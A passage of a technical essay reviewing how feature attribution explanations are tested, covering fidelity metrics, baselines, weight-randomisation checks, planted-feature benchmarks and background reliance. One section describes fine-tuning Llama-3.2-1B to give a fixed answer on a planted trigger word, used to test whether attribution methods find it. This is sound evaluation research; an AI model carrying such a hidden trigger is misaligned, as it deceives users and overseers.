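| Dependence | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features | Disturbing the selected tokens changes the output |
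| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features | The selected tokens support the output, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged |

Tests can disagree even when they all work perfectly. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four inputs and three sets of attribution scores for the same prediction. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different set first.

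They trace this to the gap mentioned earlier, that selecting tokens doesn't specify what is being claimed about them. The tests measure different quantities, so a researcher can't simply look for the most accurate one. The researcher has to decide what to claim about the selected tokens, which depends on what people will use the explanation for.

Shanklin and colleagues mainly examine a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing the reasons given in a credit refusal notice. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the notice's purpose helps determine which reference to use. They say the reference should be an applicant near the approval threshold, since the notice should show where the application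 fell short. The procedure allows this, but its published example uses a profile at the 75th percentile, in the favourable direction, on every measure.

Knowing the purpose helps less when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default when they occur together, but nothing separately. A missed payment adds 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender has the wrong figure for credit use, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

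Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately would solve this case but, like occlusion, would give no credit to either of two faults when each alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of test open. Their framework shows a lender what it has to justify, but that purpose doesn't always determine a single test.

### When the test itself is at fault

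Some researchers are more critical of these metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote a study that found some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who used reliability tests from psychology and found that metrics for image explanations don't measure the same notion of fidelity. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) warns that faithfulness metrics can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, and advises against using faithfulness as the only criterion.

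We can't tell from disagreement alone which of these views is right, since different claims and bad measurements can both cause it. A better way to find a faulty test is to vary something unrelated to faithfulness and see whether the score changes.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested ROAR by blurring attribution maps without using the picture or the model, so the blurring couldn't add any information about the model. Yet one blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. ROAD, a variant of ROAR that another team designed to reduce the information a mask's shape reveals, had the same weakness, with improvements in 78 and 76 comparisons.

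This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a better score after blurring could reflect a better selection. Blurring can't add information to the attribution map, but it can make a noisy ranking more useful. The quality of a selection depends on more than how much information the map contains. For example, reversing the sign of every attribution score preserves all the information but ruins the selection.

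The researchers' test with random masks is harder to dismiss. Using pictures of 200 bird species, they removed half of each picture at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle at a random position. Neither mask contains any information about the model, but the rectangle gets a much better ROAR score because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours more easily than a missing region. So a method can do well on ROAR by producing compact blobs. Across the methods that Song and colleagues tested, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

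Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) improves both scores by changing the model's confidence while preserving its original predictions and explanations. In the first example, a developer could leave the score for the full review at 0.90 but make the model return 1 for selection A alone and 0 for the text without it. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.55 to 0.90 and sufficiency would improve from 0.10 to −0.10, with no change to the selection or to any prediction that a user sees. This matters when developers compete on these scores, but less when someone compares two selections on a model that nobody has tuned for the test.

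The scale of a method's scores can also affect its test results. To avoid removing tokens outright, some researchers use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which treat each attribution score as a probability. In the soft sufficiency test, a token with a score of 0.8 is kept in 80% of trials. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher scores overall keeps more tokens and can look better for that reason alone.

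Huang and Chan correct each method's scores by raising them to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 keep 39% of the words on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which keep 60% without changing the ranking. After this correction, their own gradient method did well on comprehensiveness with Llama and Mistral models, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency.

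Shanklin and colleagues are therefore right about the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which would remain even if both tests were flawless. Their argument doesn't justify a test that rewards blobs or large scores, since no reader of an explanation wants to know about either. Choosing a test requires deciding which claim it should check and then checking that irrelevant changes don't affect the result.

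### What a test should report

Researchers should report the number of selected tokens with every score, since selecting the whole input always gives a sufficiency score of 0. Two methods are easiest to compare when they select the same number of tokens, or when the researchers show results for a range of selection sizes. For images, Song and colleagues also recommend reporting how smooth the maps are.

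The reference input, which replaces the removed tokens, should also be reported with the score because it can differ even within a single study. Edin and colleagues replaced removed words with a mask token in most of their models, but GPT-2 has no mask token, so they used the end-of-text token instead. Part of any difference in scores between GPT-2 and the other models could therefore come from the replacement token, even after normalisation.

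A report should say which output it measured, such as a probability or a raw score, and whether anyone retrained the model for the test. It should also identify the exact model, not just the architecture. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising AOPC even when two networks differ only in their random starting weights, because small differences in the weights can change its possible range.

Finally, an average can hide how much the results vary between inputs. Suppose one method has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 on every review, while another has 0.9 on half of them and −0.1 on the rest, which also averages 0.4. On half of the reviews, removing the tokens selected by the second method makes the model more confident, so a user who relies on the explanation of a single review has an even chance of getting a misleading one. Reporting the spread, or the share of inputs with negative scores, would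 reveal the problem.

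## What must a selection beat to count as informative?

Covering any patches of a photograph tends to lower a classifier's score. A comprehensiveness of 0.4 therefore means little without the comprehensiveness of a less informed selection to compare it with. Comparison methods provide that value by selecting tokens with a simple rule.

| Comparison method | If the selection does no better, it may only be... |
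|---|---|
| Random tokens, equal in number | causing the damage that any missing tokens would cause |
| A random connected region of equal area | benefiting from its compact shape |
| The centre of the picture, at equal area | following photographers' habit of putting the object in the middle |
| An edge detector | tracing outlines in the picture |
| The most frequent tokens in the class | listing what is common |
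| The tokens with the highest lift | listing what sets the class apart in the data |
| Attention weights | repeating a map that the model provides at almost no cost |

Of these rules, only attention depends on the model. A selection that only matches one of the others could have been made without the model, though it may still be right. If a classifier relies on beaks and beaks have the highest lift, a faithful explanation and a list ranked by lift will select the same tokens. Such a match is not evidence that the method got its information from the classifier.

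Random tokens should be the easiest to beat, but plain gradients failed to beat them when Hooker and colleagues removed pixels and retrained. A single random draw can do well by luck. If a bird's beak fills 4 of an image's 196 patches, 20 random patches will include part of it about 35% of the time, so researchers should average many draws. Scattered patches are also too weak a comparison for a method that highlights compact regions, because Song and colleagues found that removing a random rectangle does far more damage than removing scattered pixels.

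Frequency and lift suit explanations of a whole class. Yang and colleagues compared CORTEX with frequency but not with lift.

### Matching the number of tokens

Suppose two methods each rank the words of a review, and a researcher removes the top five words from each ranking one at a time. Removing method A's words lowers the model's score by 0.30, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03, and removing method B's lowers it by 0.20, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02.

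| | Total fall, 1 word | Total fall, 5 words | Fall per word, 1 word | Fall per word, 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Method B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

A is better at either size. But if the researcher tests five words from A and one from B, the score falls by an average of 0.12 per word for A and 0.20 for B, so B looks better. Later words usually add less, because a good ranking puts the strongest first and the score can't fall below zero, so dividing by the number of words favors small sets. Comparing totals has the opposite bias, since five words from B lower the score more than one word from A.

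In one such case, CORTEX with the transformer extractor lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy slightly less than the frequency list did, but it covered over a quarter fewer patches. CORTEX seems more effective per patch, lowering accuracy by 0.15 points compared with the list's 0.11, but that gap could arise just because each additional covered patch lowers accuracy less.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares three kinds of explanation on tasks that involve two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. An explanation can select single tokens, pairs of tokens (one from each text) or pairs of phrases, so the top three explanations might contain three tokens or fifteen. To match sizes, Sun counts the distinct tokens in the top phrase pairs for each input, then adds single tokens or token pairs until those selections contain the same number.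 A random selection serves as the comparison.

Sun applied this to twelve combinations of two models, two datasets and three scoring techniques. Removing single tokens changed the predicted label most often in seven of them, and removing token pairs did so in the other five. Single tokens and phrase pairs always beat random selection on this test, but token pairs from integrated gradients mostly did worse than random. When the model saw only the selected tokens, phrase pairs preserved the label best in seven combinations. But that count compares the three kinds only with each other, and on the fact-checking data both kinds of pairs struggled to beat random tokens.

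Sun's random selection matches the explanations only in average size over the dataset. If the explanations select 4 tokens from one text and 16 from another of similar length, the random comparison removes 10 from each. When each further removal does less damage, removing 10 random tokens from both texts tends to do more total damage than removing 4 from one and 16 from the other, so the comparison may be slightly too strict. Drawing a random set the same size as each text's explanation would avoid the problem.

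### Randomising the weights

An edge detector needs no trained network, but its output can look much like an attribution map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out this resemblance in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and proposed a test for attribution maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

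The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the maps used absolute or signed scores. The absolute-value maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signed maps' rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately.

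Suppose a fifth of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are strokes with a value of 1, and the rest are 0. Gradient times input gives every background pixel a score of 0, whatever the weights. Two networks with unrelated gradients will therefore produce maps whose absolute values have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both rank all the strokes above all the background. Their signed scores have a correlation of about 0. A selection based on absolute values would consist of strokes for either network, and a reader could easily mistake it for an explanation.

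Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though the labels were unrelated to its shape.

The test has serious weaknesses as a way of ranking methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise gets an excellent score. A common similarity measure for maps, SSIM, includes the factor

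$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps in a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If a method outputs fresh noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. The noisiness of plain gradients may therefore be part of the reason they pass.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no output computed from them can depend on it, so the lake should score low even when the layers above are random. In networks with residual connections, the output scores can also remain strongly correlated with the original ones after a layer is randomised. When the researchers replaced regions of the input with a blurred copy, guided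 backpropagation predicted the effects of the replacement better than plain or integrated gradients did, even though it fails the randomisation test.

Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on that task.

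These objections are strongest against tests that randomise only some of the weights or rely on small differences in similarity. A faithful map of a fully random network may still show edges, since random filters respond to them. But a selection that stays the same when every weight is random can't show what the model learned. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, and Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient.

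Recent studies still use the test but disagree about how to measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a variant of relevance propagation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after randomisation, while SSIM for the same maps was about 0.45 to 0.56.

For comparing selections, the overlap between the top tokens is more useful than the cosine similarity between whole maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer that produces its own attribution map. The maps from before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top tenths of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. For example, if one map scores four patches 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 and another scores them 0.9,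 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, the cosine similarity is 0.98, although the top two patches are entirely different.

Explanations built on concepts can fail the same comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features' automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models, so a high score is informative only if it beats the score for a random network.

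### Planted objects

Randomisation tests whether an explanation depends on the model, but not whether it selects the right tokens. To test the selection, researchers need to know already which tokens the model relies on. One way is to train the model on data in which they have inserted tokens that predict the label.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 100,000 pictures that covered every combination. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore give the objects much more importance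 in the object network than in the scene network.

GradCAM showed the largest contrast among the methods that score pixels, while guided backpropagation's maps barely differed in a related test. Yang and Kim also checked whether each method, applied to the scene network, gave a pasted object less importance than the scenery it covered. Random regions pass this check about half the time. GradCAM and plain gradients did best on it.

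Another check used a pasted dog, adjusted until it had almost no effect on a network's output. Most of the methods still gave the dog's area much more importance than before in over 80% of the pictures. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are especially prone to this error because they multiply gradients by the image's visible content.

A further experiment varied how many kinds of scene contained the same dog, so that it went from being evidence for one class to being background common to all. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered the scene network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When they appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them lowered that accuracy only from 95% to 93%. GradCAM's scores for the dog followed this change closely, while the other pixel methods' scores changed much less.

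Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network can recognise a scene from the scenery alone, even if a dog also marks it. The 19-point fall suggests that this network did use the dog, but the objection is right in general because a model may not use a planted clue.

In one experiment, researchers made an alteration to the image the only evidence for its label. They took pictures of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered only the pictures labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A network with over 95% accuracy must therefore be using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached that level.

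None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all the importance on the altered area. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% on areas that covered 40% of the picture. An uninformed method that spread importance evenly would have put 40% there, so SHAP's share was about 1.7 times that baseline, out of a possible 2.5 times. The methods also often detected a watermark better than its absence. When a picture has no watermark, the evidence is an empty corner, and hiding that corner doesn't show what would happen if a watermark were there.

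### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer then got over 97% of the labels right, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over eleven training runs.

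The network may have used the articles indirectly, since a recurrent network's vector for each word also contains information from neighbouring words. But anyone who selected words by their attention weights would have missed the only evidence in the review.

A standard stopword list would have deleted that evidence, but simple counting would have found it. The word "the" has a lift of 2 in the positive reviews because it occurs only in those reviews, which make up half of the collection. A method could therefore pass this test by counting words and ignoring the network, so comparison with lift is necessary here. Randomising the network's weights is a useful second check.

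When a benchmark plants several features, the correct explanation is again uncertain, because the model may not use all of them. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy by using the planted objects at the edge of the picture and ignoring those in the centre. A benchmark that expected explanations to select both groups would have penalised a faithful one.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the transformer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give one fixed answer whenever a prompt contained a planted trigger word. A second version followed this rule more reliably but lost more of its other abilities. The table gives the trigger word's share of the attribution.

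| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.08 | **1.00** |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions of the model, but switching versions changes the scores more than most changes of method do. The low scores in the first column may be partly accurate, if that version often responded to words other than the trigger. In a 20-token prompt, scoring every token equally would give the trigger 0.05, so integrated gradients would do no better than chance even on the reliable version.

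Occlusion's perfect score is partly due to the experiment's design, because one trigger word is a single necessary token. If the prompt contained the trigger twice, occlusion would presumably miss both copies, as it missed both halves of the beak.

Lee and colleagues also placed shapes on textured backgrounds, with every combination equally frequent so that the texture didn't help with the prediction. Integrated gradients put 95% of the attribution on the shape for a small convolutional network, but only 68% for a small vision transformer. They suspect that the transformer did worse because it has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. But the transformer classified only 82% of the pictures correctly, so it may really have used some of the background.

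Another of their tests exposed a bug in a popular software library. The test uses features that raise every class's raw score equally and so can't affect the prediction, much like background common to all classes. The library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input through the network, gave these features large scores because a normalisation step was in the wrong place. Fixing the bug reduced the error to zero.

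### Preferences for positions and words

Tests with planted evidence show whether a method finds a signal. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, asked what methods select when there is no signal to find. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of periods and commas, and labeled them at random. They then trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each on three such datasets. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new sequences. For each sequence, the researchers recorded which token each attribution method ranked first.

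With no signal in the data, the top choices should be spread evenly over positions and kinds of token. For ModernBERT on periods and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position. Their distance from an even spread was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what would result from choosing the first position three-quarters of the time. Integrated gradients spread their choices more evenly across positions, with a distance of 0.16, but selected periods more often than commas. Their distance from an even split between the two was 0.10, which would correspond to roughly 62% periods and 38% commas.

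These preferences can still come from the model, even though they can't come from the task. Suppose a network's output is 0.51 when the sequence starts with a period and 0.49 when it starts with a comma. On random labels it is right half the time, but its output depends on the first position, so a method that selects that position is faithful. Kamp and colleagues therefore also measured how much each method's choices differed from those of the other methods on the same models. The results are averages over both models and all three datasets.

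| Method | Position: distance from even spread | Position: distance from other methods | Token type: distance from even spread | Token type: distance from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | **0.39** | **0.28** | **0.22** | **0.21** |
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
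| LIME | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Plain gradients stand out in every column, so at least part of their preference for certain positions probably comes from the method. The preference varies, though. For ModernBERT on sequences of different punctuation marks, their distance from an even spread of positions was only 0.05. Disagreement with other methods also doesn't prove an error, since one method could correctly detect a quirk of the model that the others miss.

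Comprehensiveness and sufficiency didn't reveal the problem. Both were close to 0 for every method, because the models' predictions hardly changed whichever tokens the researchers removed.

Kamp and colleagues then used real sentences. The task, which the models learned almost perfectly, was to detect whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text had three sentences, and the dataset included all six orders of them. The most informative sentence therefore came first, second and third equally often, so the top-ranked word should fall in each of the three positions equally often too. For BERT, it fell in the last sentence slightly more often than that, especially in texts without a causal statement. ModernBERT showed less of this bias overall, but its results for causal texts varied by method, with a distance from an even spread of 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for SHAP.

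A developer could use the random-label experiment as another comparison. If an explanation method often selects the first word both for the real model and for a model trained on shuffled labels, the selection is weak evidence that the first word matters to the task.

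## Is background in an explanation an error or a fact about the model?

An explanation of "duck" can beat random patches and still highlight mostly lake. Some researchers count the highlighted water as noise because it is outside the object. They score an explanation by its overlap with the object, for example as the share of attribution inside a box $B$ that annotators drew around it:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i\in B}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

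Others object that this score penalises accurate explanations of any model that relies on backgrounds. The earlier bird classifier gets 0.7 of its score from the beak and 0.3 from the reeds. Shapley values give the same split, so their overlap is 0.7. A method that ignored the reeds would get a perfect 1, but a developer who trusted it would not learn that the classifier uses them.

Overlap is a reasonable test when researchers know that the model does not use the background, as was nearly the case with Yang and Kim's pasted objects. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance whether the model uses the background.

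### Highlights that come from the picture

Attribution methods sometimes highlight background that a model never learned to use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. They compared the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area with the average for the whole picture.

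For all five attribution methods, this ratio was about 1 for test pictures without the watermark and about 2 for the same pictures with it, even for networks trained without watermarks. For networks trained on either watermarked version, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 61 to 70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3%.

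The networks themselves differed in accuracy. The figures below are the probability, in per cent, that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
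| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The drop from 92.3 to 79.0 reveals that the first group of networks relied on the watermark, which the attribution maps hardly showed. But the networks in the last row, which had never seen a watermark, did worse when it appeared, especially when it was mostly on dogs, so it probably lowered their "dog" score. Highlighting the watermark may therefore be partly correct even for a network that never learned to use it, because the patch can still affect the output.

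In a further experiment, whose result is harder to dismiss, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value instead of the brightest, and trained the networks again. The networks were about as accurate as before, and the pictures contained the same information. But GradientSHAP and one version of relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, whereas before they had given it more. A pixel's numerical value therefore influences these scores, as it did when a black reference hid the black coot.

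Highlighted background can be an error of the explanation method, but overlap with the object is a poor way to detect it. A method that favours bright pixels will get a high overlap on a white duck on dark water just because the duck is bright.

### How much classifiers use backgrounds

Networks also use backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained only on the backgrounds chose the right class about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that a network trained on whole pictures uses it.

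To test that, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and onto backgrounds from random classes. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was right on 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, so the background's class accounts for only 6 points of the 20-point drop. The difference between same-class and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points for the networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained only on the nine classes.

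Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35% of pictures required their background, meaning that a network was right on the original but wrong on the version with a random background. Some of those errors could come from the new background being misleading, or from the editing, rather than from the loss of the old background. They also found that for 87.5% of objects, some background made the network answer with the background's class, but this is a worst case because they searched for the most misleading backgrounds.

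More recently, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, looked for background reliance in 38,775 unedited ImageNet photographs. They dropped each of the 196 patches in turn and recorded the fall $z_i$ in the network's confidence in the correct class. This is occlusion without a filler. Their main index divides the largest fall outside the object's box by the largest fall inside it:

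$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{i\,\in\,\text{outside}} z_i}{\max_{i\,\in\,\text{inside}} z_i}.$$

An index above 1 means the most influential patch is outside the box. A second index, A-TSI, uses average falls instead of the largest. Kang and colleagues compared three ViT-B/16 networks that were trained differently.

| Training | M-TSI: all three networks right | M-TSI: at least one wrong | A-TSI: all three right | A-TSI: at least one wrong |
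|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Pictures alone (DINO) | **0.35** | **0.83** | **0.33** | **0.44** |
| Reconstructing hidden patches (MAE) | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO had the lowest average in every column, so training seems to affect how much a network depends on content outside the box. Among correctly classified pictures, the highest M-TSI scores belonged to classes such as ping-pong ball, puck and space bar. When Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred high-scoring pictures, they found watermarks, people playing the relevant sport, and objects hardly larger than one patch. They also found boxes that missed part of the object. In those cases, a high score doesn't show that the network relied on background.

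M-TSI can be high simply because an object is small. If a box covers 10 of the 196 patches and influence has nothing to do with the object, the most influential patch will be outside the box 95% of the time. For the network trained on labels, M-TSI on correctly classified pictures fell from 0.88 for the smallest boxes to 0.51 for the largest, while A-TSI rose from 0.37 to 0.64. Kang and colleagues prefer M-TSI, but its dependence on size is a serious drawback when comparing small objects with large ones.

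Redundancy distorts both indices. In the bird classifier, occlusion gives each half of the beak a score of 0, so both indices would be infinite although the beak contributes more than the reeds. A wide lake can make both indices too low. If the remaining water makes up for any single missing patch, each patch will have almost no influence even when the network depends on the lake.

Kang and colleagues also checked their indices by adding noise to either the object or the rest of the picture, using 4,375 pictures from 20 classes. The indices and the noise test agreed on which part mattered more in 59.5 to 79.5% of pictures. This is modest support, since two unrelated measures that each ranked the object higher in 80% of pictures would agree on 68% by chance.

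Models that process pictures and text together also have this problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how they can report objects that aren't in the picture, and warns that they may rely on the background even when it contradicts the evidence for the object. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests these models on cases where a normally helpful association is misleading.

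### Confident answers from border pixels

Sometimes a few background pixels are enough for a confident prediction. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for such cases with a faster version of the search for sufficient input subsets. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence in parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person. Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet, needed on average only 9% of a picture's pixels to be at least 90% confident, and those pixels were concentrated near the borders. The pixels showed mainly the edge of the plate and the table in a picture of a pizza, and sky in a picture of a traffic light.

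On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the researchers kept the 5% of pixels that the search removed last. A ResNet20 correctly classified 92.5% of these fragments, the same as on the full pictures. Four people who tried to classify such fragments averaged 19.2% accuracy.

Some of the patterns depend on the search. The ResNet20's pixels gathered along the bottom border of CIFAR-10 pictures because of how the search broke ties, and the faster search found different subsets. Carter and colleagues reply that they ran the network on each subset and confirmed that it was sufficient. This is correct, but it only describes what the network does when nearly everything else is blank. In the full picture, the pizza was also visible. If the network still predicts "pizza" when only the plate's edge and the table are hidden, those pixels were sufficient but not necessary, like either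 adjective in "great film, superb cast". In that case, the subset reveals a weakness of the network but doesn't explain why it predicted "pizza" for that photograph.

Carter and colleagues also argue that the pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained only on such fragments classified new fragments almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify full pictures. But the search chose the pixels to preserve a particular prediction, so their positions could reveal the label, as in L2X's one-pixel selections. Consistent with this, fragments that one ResNet18 classified with 94.8% accuracy were classified correctly only 25.8% of the time by another ResNet18, yet networks trained on fragments could classify them. The positions of randomly chosen pixels can't reveal the label, and networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50 to 54% accuracy. This is still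 far above the 10% expected from guessing, so sparse pixels do contain real information, but the choice of pixels may explain part of the higher accuracy on selected fragments. Testing the networks trained on random pixels on the selected fragments would help to separate the effect of pixel choice from the information in the pixels themselves.

Whatever the answer, Carter and colleagues make a good case against overlap scoring. If a network can confidently predict a traffic light from patches of sky, a method designed to highlight what people expect would hide that.

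### Background that corrects for the light

So far, a background patch has been either unused or used as evidence for the class. It can also be used without being evidence, as with the grey light in the duck example. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple case with two inputs:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

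Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a bird's plumage and $x_2$ the brightness of a wall behind it. The signal $z$ is 1 for a duck and −1 for a chicken, and the lighting $\eta$ varies in the same way for both. The best model subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$, which leaves exactly $z$.

| Picture | Signal | Lighting | Plumage $x_1$ | Wall $x_2$ | Output $x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
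| Chicken | −1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The plumage is equally bright in both pictures, so it can't distinguish them. The wall alone predicts the class no better than chance, because the lighting is unrelated to the class. Together, the plumage and the wall identify the bird every time. If the wall's value is replaced with 0, the output is 4 for both pictures, and the model classifies the chicken as a duck.

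Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the class:

$$x_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y.$$

By this definition, any importance for the wall is an error. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all make it. For the chicken, integrated gradients with a reference of 0 give the plumage 4 and the wall −5, so a ranking by absolute value puts the wall first. The imbalance can be larger when the two patches don't receive identical light. If the lighting varies with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and has correlation $c$ between the patches, the best weights satisfy

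$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

When the correlation is 0.8 and the variation is three times as large on the plumage as on the wall, the wall's weight is 2.4 times the plumage's.

A method called Pattern gives the wall a score of 0 because it measures how each input varies with the model's output. In this example, the output always equals $z$, which is unrelated to the lighting.

The example shows that removing a token can change the output even if the token isn't informative about the class. Haufe and colleagues regard removal tests as flawed because they give better scores to methods that highlight suppressors such as the wall, but they correctly show that this model's output depends on the wall.

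*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes a feature's association with the class by itself from its association given the other features, and neither implies the other. The wall has no association with the class by itself, but when the plumage value is 4, a wall value of 3 means duck and a wall value of 5 means chicken. The wall is therefore uninformative only when considered alone.

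Chen and colleagues recommend random replacements for explaining a model, as does *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), and these replacements give the wall a nonzero score. Likely replacements don't reliably remove the suppressor's effect, which Wilming and colleagues still found in the resulting Shapley values.

Haufe and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that examples like this make it unclear what "using a feature" means. Dimming the whole scene darkens the plumage and the wall together and leaves the output the same, but darkening only the wall in the image file changes the output. The model is sensitive to the wall's pixels but not to the lighting, so an explanation has to specify which change it is about.

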